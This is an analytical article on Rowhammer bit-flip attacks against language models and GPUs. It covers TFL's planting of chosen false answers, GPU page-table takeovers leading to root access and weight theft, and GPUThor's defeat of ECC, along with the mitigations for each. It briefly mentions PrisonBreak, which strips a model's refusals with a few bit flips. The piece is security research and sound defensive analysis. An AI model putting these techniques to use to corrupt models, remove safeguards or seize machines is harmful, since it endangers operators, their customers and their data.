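*TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) applied the method to language models. The same researchers had already shown in *SBFA* that one simulated bit flip could ruin a model. In *TFL*, they aimed to make the model give a chosen wrong answer to a particular question and otherwise keep working.

One attack used two questions, about the first president of the United States and the highest mountain in the world. Its search scores each possible bit flip by how much it favours a false answer, with a penalty for damage on unrelated questions. The search stops when the attack works or after 50 flips.

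The attack stayed well below the limit in the main tests. Changing both answers took 3 or 4 flips in Qwen3-8B, 7 in a DeepSeek model with 14 billion weights, and 13 or 14 in Llama 3.1 8B. The new answers were false but plausible, such as naming William Henry Harrison, the ninth president, as the first. Making Qwen3-8B give two invented or unrelated names instead took 32 flips and did more damage to its other answers.

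The claim that TFL causes little or no harm elsewhere is harder to accept. The paper doesn't give the models' scores before the attack, but it reports scores after PrisonBreak, an attack that removes a model's safety training. The INT8 versions of the three models answered 61 to 71 percent of general-knowledge questions correctly after PrisonBreak, but only 36 to 52 percent after TFL. A user who asked the model many factual questions could well notice a drop of that size.

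The hardware part of the work is much smaller than the model part. The search for model bits to flip ran on a server with two A100 GPUs. The team tested Rowhammer on a separate desktop computer with a 2012 Intel i7-3770 processor and two 4 GB DDR3 memory modules, following the DeepHammer method. They found 5,490,033 bits that could flip, split almost evenly between flips from 0 to 1 and flips from 1 to 0.

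If that count covers both modules in full, about one bit in 25,000 would flip in a given direction, so an attacker would be unlikely to be able to flip a particular bit of the model's data where it already is. But if the attacker can choose the physical page, about 84 pages, on average, would have a weak cell at any given position that flips in the right direction. Finding a suitable page on this computer would be easy, and the main difficulty would be getting the model's data onto it.

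The paper says that the team flipped bits on the desktop, but not how often this succeeded or how long it took. It also doesn't say whether the accuracy figures come from a model altered by Rowhammer or in software. The desktop's 8 gigabytes of memory would make a full test difficult, since even the smallest model needs about that much at one byte per weight, before counting the operating system. The team also tried Rowhammer on a DDR4 module but reports no result.

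TFL therefore gives good evidence that a few flips can plant a false answer, and that an old computer has plenty of memory cells where those flips could occur. It doesn't show the whole attack working on a language model in use, and its only detailed hardware result is for memory without TRR.

### How exposed are DDR4 and DDR5?

Attacks on newer memory exist, but most have other targets. DDR4 has been vulnerable since researchers learned to get past TRR, and newer processors have not fixed this. *ρHammer* describes how to revive the attack on recent Intel desktops, with test machines up to the i7-14700K and DDR4 modules made between 2020 and 2023.

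DDR5 at first looked much safer. ZenHammer, a 2024 study cited by Guo and colleagues, flipped bits on only one of ten DDR5 modules. Later work they cite attributes this resistance to more frequent refreshes and undocumented protections rather than stronger cells. If that is right, an attacker who learns how the protections work can expect to find many weak cells.

*Phoenix* (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) studied target row refresh (TRR) in one manufacturer's DDR5 memory. It found far fewer blind spots than in DDR4, with the remaining ones spread over many refresh intervals. To use them, an attack has to stay in sync with thousands of refreshes, and earlier methods fell out of sync. The Phoenix attack detects when it has missed a refresh and corrects its timing. It flipped bits on all 15 DDR5 modules tested.

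The team then used such flips to gain root access (full control of the operating system) on a desktop with default settings, in as little as 109 seconds. The experiment did not involve a language model, but an attacker with root access can overwrite a model's weights directly, without finding critical bits. For a model on a shared machine, this may be a more practical threat than flipping individual weight bits.

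The result is weaker evidence about servers. All 15 modules came from SK Hynix, which SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5* describes as the largest DRAM manufacturer. Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities* notes that the team used only AMD's Zen 4 platform. Modules from other makers may be more resistant or may just need a different attack. Servers also use a different type of module, and Google notes that they have ECC switched on by default, which makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out. Google and the engineering company Antmicro have built a board for testing server modules, but it sends commands straight to the memory, so it can't show whether an ordinary program could flip bits on a working server.

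A more reliable protection, called PRAC, counts activations for every row instead of a small sample and alerts the system when a count gets too high. According to Google, the PRAC standard is complete, but current DDR5 systems don't support it. A simpler measure, refresh management, gives frequently activated rows extra time to recover. It is already part of the DDR5 standard, but Sims reports in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that processors with DDR5 controllers have yet to implement it.

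For now, manufacturers can change how existing memory refreshes itself. In October 2026, Antipov reported in *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки* that new firmware for some of AMD's Ryzen desktop boards turns on Mixed Refresh Mode by default to defend against Rowhammer. It is unclear how much this slows the system. The Phoenix team measured an 8.4 percent slowdown when it tripled the refresh rate, but AMD's mode works differently. Some manually tuned memory may become unstable under the new mode, and users who switch back lose the extra protection. Antipov also notes that no real attack using Rowhammer has been confirmed, so the evidence of danger still comes from laboratories.

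## What can one user of a GPU do to another user's model?

Most large language models run from GPU memory, which is DRAM and has the same weakness as a server's main memory. In the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, published in 2025, researchers damaged models that shared a GPU with the attacker's program. By April 2026, three teams had used bit flips to take over all of a GPU's memory and, in some configurations, the whole computer. Their successful attacks were on cards with GDDR6 memory, which many workstations and some cloud servers use.

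### How users share a GPU

Operators can divide a GPU among users in several ways, and the risk depends largely on whether the users' data is in the same memory banks. Rowhammer disturbs only rows close to the one the attacker keeps opening, so it can't affect data in other banks.

With time-slicing, the GPU runs one user's program for a short turn and then switches to the next. Each program's data can stay in memory while the others run. *GPUHammer* gives the default turn in common scheduling software as 250 milliseconds. The memory it tested refreshes about every 23 milliseconds, so one turn lasts more than ten refresh cycles, long enough to flip a bit.

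Programs from different users can also run at the same time. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) allows this by giving each program some of the chip's processing blocks while all the programs share the same memory.

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), a feature of some NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, divides the hardware into partitions. Each partition has its own memory channels (the connections between the chip and its memory) and therefore its own memory banks.

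A virtual GPU appears to a virtual machine as its own card, although several virtual machines may be taking turns on one physical card. *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (Jin, Guo and Zhang, 2026) describes virtual GPUs as widely deployed, for example in cloud desktops. The paper is about leaking information between virtual machines rather than causing faults.

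| Sharing mode | What the users share | Can their data be in the same bank? |
|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Processing blocks, in turns, and memory | Yes |
| Concurrent processes (MPS) | The chip and its memory, at the same time | Yes |
| Hardware partitions (MIG) | The card, but not the memory channels | No |
| Time-sliced virtual GPUs | Processing blocks, in turns, and the memory chips | Probably, but none of these attacks tested it |
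| One customer per GPU | Nothing on the GPU | No other customer's data is present |

Users who share unpartitioned memory almost always share banks too. *GPUHammer* found that the RTX A6000, which has 48 gigabytes of memory, places consecutive small pieces of data in different banks. The weights of a language model that fills many gigabytes are therefore spread across practically every bank, as is the data of any other large program on the card.

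### The first bit flips on a graphics card

GPU memory is harder to hammer than main memory. NVIDIA doesn't publish how addresses map to banks and rows, and each read takes about four times as long as on a CPU. The memory also refreshes more often, which leaves less time to disturb a row, and it has a protection similar to the target row refresh (TRR) in DDR4.

*GPUHammer* worked out the memory layout by timing pairs of reads, since two reads from different rows of the same bank take slightly longer. It made up for the slow memory by using the GPU's ability to run thousands of operations in parallel, sending new reads while earlier ones were still in progress.

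The team found eight bits that flipped in four banks of one A6000, with at least one in each bank. These cells needed about as many activations to flip as cells in earlier tests of DDR4. The search took around 30 hours per bank, and the card has about 384 banks. Searching the whole card at that speed would take more than a year, but an attacker may need only one suitable flip.

The team then used four of the eight flips against five image classifiers with FP16 weights, but did not target any language models. Two of the flips hit the top exponent bit of a weight. One of them cut the accuracy of ResNet50, a standard classifier, from 80.26 to 0.08 percent. Random guessing among the 1,000 categories would score 0.1 percent. The other two flips hit fraction bits and changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

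These figures are the worst result from 50 attempts per model. The model was at a different place in memory each time, so the flip hit a different weight. Selecting the worst result matters less than it might seem, because all 50 attempts took about half an hour and fewer could be enough. With one of the harmful flips, the five models had lost, on average, more than 99 percent of their original accuracy after eight attempts.

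The same two flips could also damage language models stored in BF16, because the top exponent bit is in the same position within the two bytes in BF16 as in FP16. As in the earlier simulations, though, most weights would probably be poor targets.

The experiment also relied on the victim using a memory manager that immediately reuses any memory another program has released. This let the attacker influence where the model's weights went. The team left NVIDIA's standard way of allocating memory, which waits longer before reusing it, for future work.

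An attacker who chooses which bits to flip can do more than lower a model's accuracy. *PrisonBreak* (2024) removes a language model's refusals with at most 25 bit flips, and *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the Rowhammer attacks on GPUs.

*GPUHammer* found no bit flips on two other cards, a data-centre A100 with HBM memory and a laptop RTX 3080 with GDDR6. It tested one card of each type and four banks on each, so the result doesn't show that either type is safe. These cards may have stronger memory cells or different built-in protection, or error correction inside the A100's memory chips may have hidden single flips.

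### More flips on more cards

The team found eight bit flips on a single A6000, which might have been an unusually weak card. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 high-end NVIDIA GPUs from two generations, Ampere and the newer Ada. They report that nearly all the A6000s, which are Ampere cards, were vulnerable, which largely rules out that explanation.

Later researchers began with a method much like the one in *GPUHammer* and found 11 flips in four banks of their own A6000, fairly close to the earlier result. With an improved method, they averaged 129 flips per bank, about 64 times as many as in *GPUHammer*. Much of the gain came from finding out which rows are physically next to each other, which lets an attacker disturb a row from both sides. They had to work this out because neighbouring addresses on this card don't always belong to neighbouring rows.

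*GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, independently extended the attack to the RTX 3060, a common desktop card. Their slides report more than 1,100 bit flips on it. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* puts the number at 1,171, with 202 on an A6000. It also reports that cards with the newer GDDR6X and GDDR7 memory were tested and not compromised.

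These counts aren't directly comparable, because one is an average per bank and the others are totals from searches that may have covered different amounts of memory. But they do show that the problem is much larger than the original eight flips suggested. *GPUThor* (Lin and Qu, 2026) has since reported at least 500 times as many flips as earlier GPU attacks, including some that ECC cannot correct.

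More bit flips help an attacker because most flips are useless for a precise attack. Hu and colleagues point out that taking over a machine requires a flip at a specific position in a specific kind of data. With only two flips per bank, an attacker might search for weeks without finding a suitable one.

### From damaged data to control of the GPU

The page table keeps a program out of other users' memory. Each program on a GPU has its own table, which only the driver is supposed to change. NVIDIA cards store these tables in GPU memory, in the same kind of cells as other data. An entry is essentially the number of a physical page. If one bit of that number flips, the program's address leads to a different page, and the GPU cannot detect that the driver didn't make the change.

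The new page is usually useless to the attacker. The attack succeeds when the altered entry points to a page that holds part of the attacker's own page table. The attacker's program can then edit the table as if it were ordinary data and add entries for any page on the card. It needs no more bit flips, because it can now read and write all of GPU memory with normal instructions.

The driver offers some protection against this. Lin, Yan and colleagues found that it first puts page tables in a region far from user data. But when that region fills up, the driver takes space from the pool that users draw on, so a page table can end up beside rows the attacker controls. All three teams found ways to influence where page tables go.

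Wan and colleagues targeted one level higher, the directory that records where each page table is. A bit flip there can make the GPU treat a page written by the attacker as a genuine page table. The result is the same, but the attacker gains a whole false table instead of one false entry.

In *GPUHammer*, one of the victim's weights had to be in a weak memory cell, and the damage depended on which weight it was. But in a page-table attack, the victim's data can be anywhere on the card, because the attacker flips a bit in their own program's page table.

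The page-table attack also weakens the argument for hardware partitions (MIG). *GPUHammer* argues that MIG stops its attack because no two customers share a bank, but a page-table attack doesn't require them to. It is still unclear whether the hardware would stop a false page-table entry from leading from one partition into another. Lin, Yan and colleagues list the effect of MIG as unknown, along with the effect of confidential computing, which gives each customer one or more entire GPUs.

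The published attack relies on unified virtual memory, a feature that moves data automatically between the GPU and main memory. It doesn't work on virtual GPUs that take turns on one card, a common arrangement, because they lack this feature. A different way of steering page tables might work there, but nobody has shown one.

### What full access means for a model

Lin, Yan and colleagues report that they read a language model's weights from a long-running inference server that shared their GPU. For a company that keeps its weights secret, this could be worse than a damaged model, because the company can reload damaged weights in minutes but can't take back a stolen copy.

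Weights are also an easy target for this kind of theft because they stay in GPU memory for a long time. The same team recovered an encryption key in 44 of 1,000 attempts, even though the key was in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds at a time.

An attacker with enough access to steal a private model can overwrite any of its weights directly, so they would hardly need to search the stolen copy for its critical bits. In principle, the attacker could also read customers' conversations from the cache of past tokens.

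Lin, Yan and colleagues also showed that an attacker can ruin a model without touching its weights. They attacked cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, whose code is in GPU memory while a model runs. They disabled a single branch, an instruction that decides which part of the code runs next. The accuracy of five image classifiers fell from between 57 and 80 percent to about 0.1 percent, which is the level of guessing. The paper's introduction rounds this down to 0 percent.

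The library contained 5,436 candidate branches, and 1,000 random attempts did not find one that harmed all the models. A systematic search on one classifier found one in under two hours, and the same change then ruined the other four. An attacker can run this search in advance on another machine with the same software.

The attack leaves the weights correct, so an operator who compares them with a clean copy finds nothing wrong, and it changed the running time by less than 7 percent. The paper calls the attack stealthy, but anyone who looked at the answers would notice that the classifier was almost always wrong. A subtler change to the code might be harder to spot, but the experiment was designed to find the most harmful branch.

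The team did not report this test on a language model. The general approach should carry over, because language models also depend heavily on matrix multiplication. But they may use other routines in the library, or not use the library at all, so the branch that ruined the classifiers might have no effect on them.

### From the GPU to the rest of the computer

A GPU reads and writes the server's main memory, for example to fetch a model's weights, so each entry in its page table also records whether the page is in the GPU's own memory or in main memory. An attacker who can edit the table can change this setting and point the GPU at main memory.

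The attacker's access to main memory then depends on the IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of that memory a device may reach. If it is off, the GPU can reach all of main memory, including the operating system. Hu et al. and Wan et al. both gained full read and write access this way, and Wan et al. used it to get root access.

According to the GeForge slides, the attack reaches main memory only when the IOMMU is disabled. Tom's Hardware writes that GeForge works "even when IOMMU is disabled", which is easy to misread as meaning that disabling the IOMMU makes the attack harder.

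If the IOMMU is on, the GPU can reach only the memory areas that the driver has set aside for communicating with it. Lin, Yan and colleagues still got root access. Normally, only trusted components of the GPU write in those areas, so the driver accepts much of what it finds there without checking it. The team found dozens of places where the driver did this. By planting a false value in one of them, they made the driver overwrite operating system memory that the GPU could not reach directly.

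The IOMMU worked as intended in this attack. The weakness was in the driver, which runs with full rights on the main processor and trusted the GPU. The team also exploited this weakness on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card, but they simulated the bit flips because they had found no real Rowhammer flips on either card.

The attacker must already know where certain parts of the operating system are in memory, which the team assumed was possible through other known leaks. The attack also leaves the GPU unusable until someone resets it. An operator would probably notice that, but by then the attacker would already control the machine.

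| Attack | Cards with real flips | Flips found | IOMMU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 8 in four banks | Plays no part | Image classifiers reduced to guessing |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 129 per bank on average | Off | Access to all GPU memory and main memory |
| GeForge | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | 1,171 and 202 | Off for access to main memory | The same access, then root |
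| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Builds on GPUHammer's method | Works with it on | Access to all GPU memory, then root |

NVIDIA could block much of this in software. Lin, Yan and colleagues suggest that the driver keep page tables permanently apart from user data, which would make it much harder to flip a bit in a page table. They also suggest that the driver check every value it receives from the GPU, which would close the route to root access without any change to the memory. Neither measure would stop the simpler attack on another user's weights, because weights have to be in ordinary user memory.

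The team told NVIDIA about the attack in November 2025, and later told Google, Amazon and Microsoft. NVIDIA replied that it might update its existing security notice on Rowhammer. Google paid a $600 reward.

### How common are the conditions?

All the attacks in the table require the attacker to run a program on the GPU, though the program needs no special rights. A customer who uses a model only through a website or a programming interface therefore cannot hammer the provider's memory with these methods.

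People who can run such programs include users of a shared workstation or university cluster, and cloud customers whose containers share a GPU. Lin, Yan and colleagues cite Google and Alibaba documentation on sharing GPUs among containers, so such sharing is a normal product feature. That doesn't mean the companies put different customers on the same GPU, since one customer may use the feature to divide a GPU among its own programs. An attacker would then first have to break into one of those programs.

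Even on a workstation with only one user, a malicious program could use the GPU to go from ordinary user rights to root. The program might be hidden in a software package that someone installed to run a model.

Root access is most useful to an attacker when containers share a server, because they all depend on the same operating system. An attacker who controls that system can reach the other containers, including models on other GPUs in the server. Root access is much less useful to a customer who rents a whole GPU with a virtual machine, because the driver normally runs inside that virtual machine, where the customer already has root. The published attacks don't escape the virtual machine.

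The attacks in the table also assume that ECC is off. Hu and colleagues say that this is the default on GPUs with GDDR6 memory, because ECC takes up some of the memory and slows the card. Lin, Yan and colleagues found two unnamed cloud providers that offered A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. According to *GPUHammer*, Amazon and Google let their cloud customers turn ECC off. The setting therefore exists in commercial clouds, but two providers are too few to show how common it is.

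The IOMMU is less of an obstacle to attackers than it could be because it is off by default in a computer's firmware settings, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), which quotes the news site Ars Technica. NVIDIA and AMD recommend turning it on. Cloud providers may well do so, but a small company with its own workstation is less likely to.

The risk also depends on the type of card. The flips in the table come from the RTX A6000 and RTX 3060, both Ampere cards with GDDR6. Lin, Yan and colleagues read NVIDIA's security notice as suggesting that later generations may also be affected, but the notice does not demonstrate flips on those cards. The largest language models mostly run on data-centre accelerators with HBM, where none of these teams has shown a flip.

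A model is therefore most exposed when it runs on a GDDR6 card with ECC off, alongside programs from people the operator doesn't trust. None of these papers measures how many language models run that way. This setup is more plausible for a small model on a shared research machine or a low-cost cloud service than for a leading commercial chatbot.

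## Does error correction stop these attacks?

ECC stops most of the attacks described so far. It repairs a single flipped bit in each block of memory, and the earlier GPU attacks almost never flipped two bits in the same block. In August 2026, Lin and Qu published the full results for GPUThor, which flips so many bits that some blocks contain two or three errors. The attack gave an ordinary program root access on a workstation with ECC enabled, but only on one card and after days of preparation.

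### How SECDED finds an error

The standard error-correcting code for server memory adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data. Those 64 bits can hold four BF16 weights.

Seven of the check bits help locate an error. The data bits and these seven check bits are numbered from 1 to 71 in binary. Each of the seven covers the positions whose number has a 1 in a particular binary digit, and is set so that the bits in those positions contain an even number of 1s. The memory controller counts again when it reads the block. If one bit has flipped, the odd counts show which binary digits of its position are 1. For example, a flip at position 5, which is 101 in binary, makes the counts for the digits worth 4 and 1 odd.

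The eighth check bit makes the count of 1s in the whole block even. After any odd number of flips, that count is odd.

If the bits at positions 3 and 5 both flip, their effects cancel in the digit the two positions share, and the counts point to position 6. But the whole block still has an even number of 1s, which rules out a single flip there. Many other pairs of flips would give the same result, so the controller can't repair the block and reports an uncorrectable error.

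Three flips are worse. Flips at positions 3, 5 and 9 together point to position 15 and leave an odd number of 1s, exactly as a single flip at position 15 would. The controller therefore flips bit 15, which was correct, records a successful correction, and passes on a block with four wrong bits.

| Flipped positions | 1s in the whole block | Position the counts point to | What the controller does |
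|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Odd | 5 | Repairs the bit |
| 3 and 5 | Even | 6 | Reports an uncorrectable error |
| 3, 5 and 9 | Odd | 15 | Flips a correct bit, leaving four wrong ones |

In this simple layout, about three quarters of all possible triple flips cause a false repair. The rest point to a bit number above 71, which doesn't exist, so the controller reports an uncorrectable error. Real memory controllers may arrange the bits differently, but no SECDED code can catch every triple flip.

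NVIDIA keeps the error-correcting code in its GPUs secret, so Lin and Qu inferred its structure from how a card responded to bit flips. Every uncorrectable error involved at least two flips within 32 bytes, but the card sometimes corrected two flips within 32 bytes. They concluded that the code protects each half of the 32 bytes separately, with 8 check bits for 128 bits of data.

A full SECDED code for 128 data bits needs nine check bits, and this one has eight. With one check bit reserved for the whole block, the other seven can identify only 127 positions, while the data bits and those seven check bits occupy 135. NVIDIA's code may therefore treat some double flips as single ones, or it may use its check bits in another way. When the card reported an uncorrectable error, it also often changed more bits, leaving between 2 and 13 wrong, which an ordinary SECDED decoder wouldn't do. The inferred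 structure is useful for estimating the risk, but it is probably not the exact design.

### Why more flips defeat the code

The chance of two flips in one block rises with the square of the number of flips. If n flips fall at random among B blocks, about n²/2B blocks will contain two flips. A gigabyte has about 67 million blocks of 16 bytes, the size that Lin and Qu inferred.

The strongest earlier GPU attack, GDDRHammer, reportedly produced 758 flips per gigabyte. At that density, the expected rate is about one double flip per 230 gigabytes, and an RTX A6000 has only 48 gigabytes of memory. The original attack in *GPUHammer* produced 16 flips per gigabyte, which makes a double flip far less likely.

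GPUThor reached between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four Ampere cards with ECC off. Earlier GPU attacks used decoy rows to get past target row refresh (TRR), and opened the decoys about as often as the rows next to the target. GPUThor spends more of its time on the rows that cause the flips. Its best result is about two-thirds of the 550,000 flips per gigabyte that Blacksmith, an attack on main memory, reached on DDR4.

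The expected numbers in the table come from applying the formula above to the average number of flips per bank. The observed numbers are Lin and Qu's counts for four banks on each card.

| Card | Flips per gigabyte, ECC off | Double flips expected by chance | Double flips observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 266 | 306 |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 49 | 53 |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 10 | 15 |
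| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 10 | 13 |

The 387 double flips are only slightly more than chance would predict, and differences between stronger and weaker banks could account for much of the gap. GPUThor seems to flip enough bits that some fall in the same block, without needing a special way to flip neighbouring bits together. The A5000 also had two triple flips within 16 bytes, which ECC might have miscorrected.

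With ECC off, the extra flips make the earlier page-table attack much faster. On the A6000, finding a usable flip and gaining root access took 21.9 hours with the older hammering method and 1.1 minutes with GPUThor.

### What happened with ECC on

Lin and Qu could test ECC only on the A6000, which they had in their laboratory. The other three cards were in the cloud, and the provider gave customers no way to turn ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack gains root access on all four cards with ECC on, but Lin and Qu demonstrated this only on the A6000.

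Hammering four banks of that card caused 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption. Each bank averaged 23.5 uncorrectable errors in a day of hammering, or roughly one an hour. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) gives a lower rate of one every two hours, based on 11 errors in a single bank.

Each uncorrectable error stops every program on the card and leaves it unusable until someone resets it. Lin and Qu use an estimate of 0.3 hours for restarting a cloud server. The cost of a full day of hammering is then:

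- 23.5 errors × 0.3 hours = 7.05 hours of repairs
- 24 hours of hammering + 7.05 hours of repairs = 31.05 hours in total
- 7.05 ÷ 31.05 = about 22.7 percent downtime, or almost 5.5 hours in each calendar day

This assumes the attacker can start again as soon as the machine is back. A provider that suspended the account after a few crashes would lose far less time. But the calculation leaves out other losses, such as unfinished answers and the time needed to reload a large model. For the weaker A5000, Lin and Qu estimate one uncorrectable error every 20 minutes with ECC on. With the same repair time, that card would be down for almost half the day.

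Repeated errors can also make a healthy card look defective. After an uncorrectable error, the card retires the affected row of memory and replaces it with a spare at the next reset. Each bank has eight spares. The A6000 used up all eight in one bank within 18 hours, and the ninth error set a flag that makes the card eligible for replacement. Lin and Qu warn that dishonest owners could use this to get new cards under warranty. An operator could also mistake an attack for ordinary wear and replace the card without looking for the program responsible.

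### Why late detection still matters

An uncorrectable error should cause nothing worse than a crash, because the hardware detects that the data is wrong. On the A6000, though, programs already running on the GPU could continue for about 10 milliseconds after the error and use the wrong value.

That is enough time to take over the computer through a damaged page-table entry. Lin and Qu used one to change, in less than a millisecond, the record of the program's user rights in main memory. The GPU then stopped, but the attacker's program on the main processor kept its root access. Of the 94 uncorrectable errors, 26 were suitable for this attack.

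The method works only if the IOMMU is off. The silent corruption was more useful to the attacker because nothing stopped the program afterwards. Lin and Qu could combine it with the earlier GPUBreach attack to gain root access even with the IOMMU on. That result depends on one silent error on one card, so it shows that the attack is possible but gives little idea of how often an attacker would find such an error.

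Finding suitable weak bits without triggering the error handling also took about four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes, compared with about a minute for the whole attack on the same card with ECC off. The experiment assumed a machine with only one tenant, where the placement of data in GPU memory is predictable. It did not show that one cloud customer could take over a GPU shared with another while ECC was on, though such a customer could still crash it.

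These experiments did not target a language model. An attacker who gains root access can change or copy a model's weights, as with the earlier attacks, but flipping bits in a chosen weight directly is much harder with ECC on. ECC repairs a single flip, and a double flip normally stops the service, so the operator has to load a fresh copy. Only a silent error would leave a wrong weight in place without a warning, and it would have to hit a weight that matters. The A6000 produced one silent error in half a gigabyte of tested memory. ECC therefore protects individual weights better than it protects the computer as a whole.

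ECC can also help reveal an attack, because the card counts the errors it corrects, and an attack causes many of them before it produces a useful double or triple flip. An administrator can watch for a sudden rise in the count, but so can the attacker, because ordinary programs can read it. After a few thousand errors, the counter becomes unreliable and mostly stops rising, so a steady count from then on is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

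### ECC in server memory

Attackers bypassed ECC in server memory before they bypassed it on GPUs. Lin and Qu cite ECCploit, which worked on DDR3 modules with ECC, and ECC.fail, a 2025 attack on DDR4 servers. Both attacks exploited the extra time a processor takes to read a block when it has to correct an error.

An attacker can use this delay to find weak bits one at a time, even though ECC repairs each one, and later flip several in the same block at once. The GPUs that Lin and Qu tested have no such delay in individual reads, but the error counter and a program's running time provide similar information.

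These attacks weaken the argument that a model in server memory is safe because servers normally have ECC, but they don't show that damaging the model would be practical. The attacker would need two or three weak bits in the same block, and the model's data would have to be in that block at the right moment.

Newer memory such as DDR5 adds a second layer called on-die ECC, which repairs some errors inside the memory chip before the data leaves it. The Phoenix attack still flipped bits in DDR5 memory. On-die ECC hides many single flips from an attacker, but like SECDED, it can fail when several bits flip close together.

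### Is data-centre GPU memory safe?

Lin and Qu found no bit flips on the other cards they tried, but they tested only a gigabyte of memory on each. These cards included an A30 (their only card with HBM), an RTX 4090 with GDDR6X, and several newer cards with GDDR6, among them the L4 and L40 used in data centres.

The type of memory doesn't fully explain the results. The paper says that GPUThor works on every GDDR6 card it tested from the GA10x family of Ampere chips. But its appendix lists two GDDR6 cards from that family, the A10 and a laptop RTX 3080, among the cards without bit flips. Their memory may have stronger cells or better protection against hammering, or an attack designed for the A6000 may not suit them.

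The evidence for HBM is weaker than the list of cards suggests. GPUThor tested one A30, and the earlier GPUHammer experiment tested four banks of one A100. According to CyberInsider (2026), NVIDIA says that the same hammering patterns caused no flips on the GDDR6X and HBM2e devices tested, but a different pattern might still work.

Laboratory tests show that repeatedly opening rows of HBM can flip bits in neighbouring rows. In *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory*, Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues (2023) tested six HBM2 chips on programmable circuit boards instead of GPUs. With refresh and ECC off, they found flips in every tested row. In the weakest row, a bit flipped after each of the two neighbouring rows had been opened 14,531 times. This took 1.3 milliseconds, about a twenty-fifth of the normal time between refreshes.

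In the chip with the highest rate, an average of about 1 percent of the bits in a row flipped. At that rate, about one in six 72-bit blocks would have at least two flips, and SECDED would fail constantly. An attacker on a working GPU would not come close to these conditions just by running a program, because refresh would keep restoring the cells.

Olgun and colleagues also discovered an undocumented form of TRR, one of the chip's own defences, in an HBM2 chip and found a way around it. They found that some parts of a chip were up to twice as vulnerable as others, so an attacker could save time by concentrating on the weakest parts.

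The results from these boards remain unproven on a working accelerator. The boards let the researchers send commands straight to the memory, but a program on a GPU has to go through caches and a memory controller that can delay or combine its requests. None of the GPU experiments discussed here flipped a bit in HBM from an ordinary program. The bare-chip tests make such an attack physically plausible, so the lack of bit flips on two GPUs does not show that HBM is safe.

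Current accelerators also have protections that these older HBM2 chips lacked. Lin and Qu note that HBM3 and GDDR7 support on-die ECC. NVIDIA's A100 and later data-centre GPUs have error containment, which stops the program affected by an uncorrectable error without stopping every other program on the card. This would make it harder for one customer to crash another's model. Some GPUs in the newer Blackwell generation can also replace a whole memory channel after repeated failures.

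None of these measures reliably stops a triple flip that SECDED miscorrects as if it were a single flip. The Next Web reports a claim that root access could still be possible on the A100, but that holds only if an attacker can cause triple flips there, and Lin and Qu report no flips on an A100.

Google's TPUs and AMD's data-centre accelerators also use HBM, but with different memory controllers from NVIDIA's. The absence of flips on an A30 is therefore only weak evidence that they are safe, and an attack that works on an NVIDIA card might not work on them.

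### NVIDIA's advice and the cost of following it

NVIDIA published its first notice on GPU Rowhammer in July 2025. The Hacker News quotes NVIDIA as saying that system-level ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem", which was a fair summary of the GPUHammer results. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, NVIDIA advised users to make sure ECC was on for workstation and data-centre GPUs from Volta to Blackwell. On-die ECC turns on automatically on the Hopper and Blackwell cards that have it.

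The second notice, from August 2026, is more cautious. OSG (2026), which coordinates a pool of shared research computers, summarised it for their operators. NVIDIA still recommends ECC but tells users to combine it with the IOMMU and not to treat it as a complete defence. A driver update alone doesn't fully solve the problem either. NVIDIA also advises operators to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, review how users share GPUs, and choose data-centre products where they need more assurance.

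The recommendation to use data-centre products is reasonable because error containment limits the damage from a crash. But the evidence that these products resist bit flips comes from a small number of cards that had no flips.

OSG's pool, which lets researchers run their own programs on other institutions' machines, has included A10 and RTX 2080 Ti cards. Both use GDDR6, but it is unclear whether either is vulnerable. NVIDIA hasn't identified either card as vulnerable, and GPUThor found no flips on an A10 and did not test an RTX 2080 Ti. OSG therefore asks administrators to inventory their cards and prioritize shared systems with GDDR6.

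Turning on ECC reduces usable memory and can slow programs by up to 10 percent. On the GDDR6 cards, the check bits take up 6.25 percent of the memory, so a 48-gigabyte card loses 3 gigabytes. A model that barely fits may then need a second GPU or stronger quantization, and other models have less room for the cache of past tokens. These drawbacks help explain why some providers leave ECC off, but they are small compared with losing control of a server that runs other people's programs.

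The attack code for GPUThor is due to become public on 15 November 2026, according to The Next Web. Ankura (2026), a consultancy, knew of no active use of the attack as of 28 August. A public release would let other researchers test more cards, but it would also save attackers much of the work of developing the method.

### Stronger protection inside the memory

A stronger code could correct more than one flip per block. Lin and Qu suggest Chipkill, a type of ECC that can recover from the failure of an entire memory chip. It would handle many of the double and triple flips that defeat SECDED, but it could need more check bits and slow the memory further. A higher flip rate puts more flips in each block, so a dense enough attack could overwhelm a stronger code too.

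Other remedies are meant to prevent the flips. AMD recommends refreshing memory more often than the standard rate, in addition to using ECC, but memory can't serve ordinary requests while it refreshes.

Refresh management and per-row activation counting (PRAC), which engineers developed for main memory, could do the same job more selectively on GPUs. Lin and Qu think refresh management may help explain why they found no bit flips in GDDR6X, since some of those chips already use it. With PRAC, an attacker couldn't hide a busy row among decoys.

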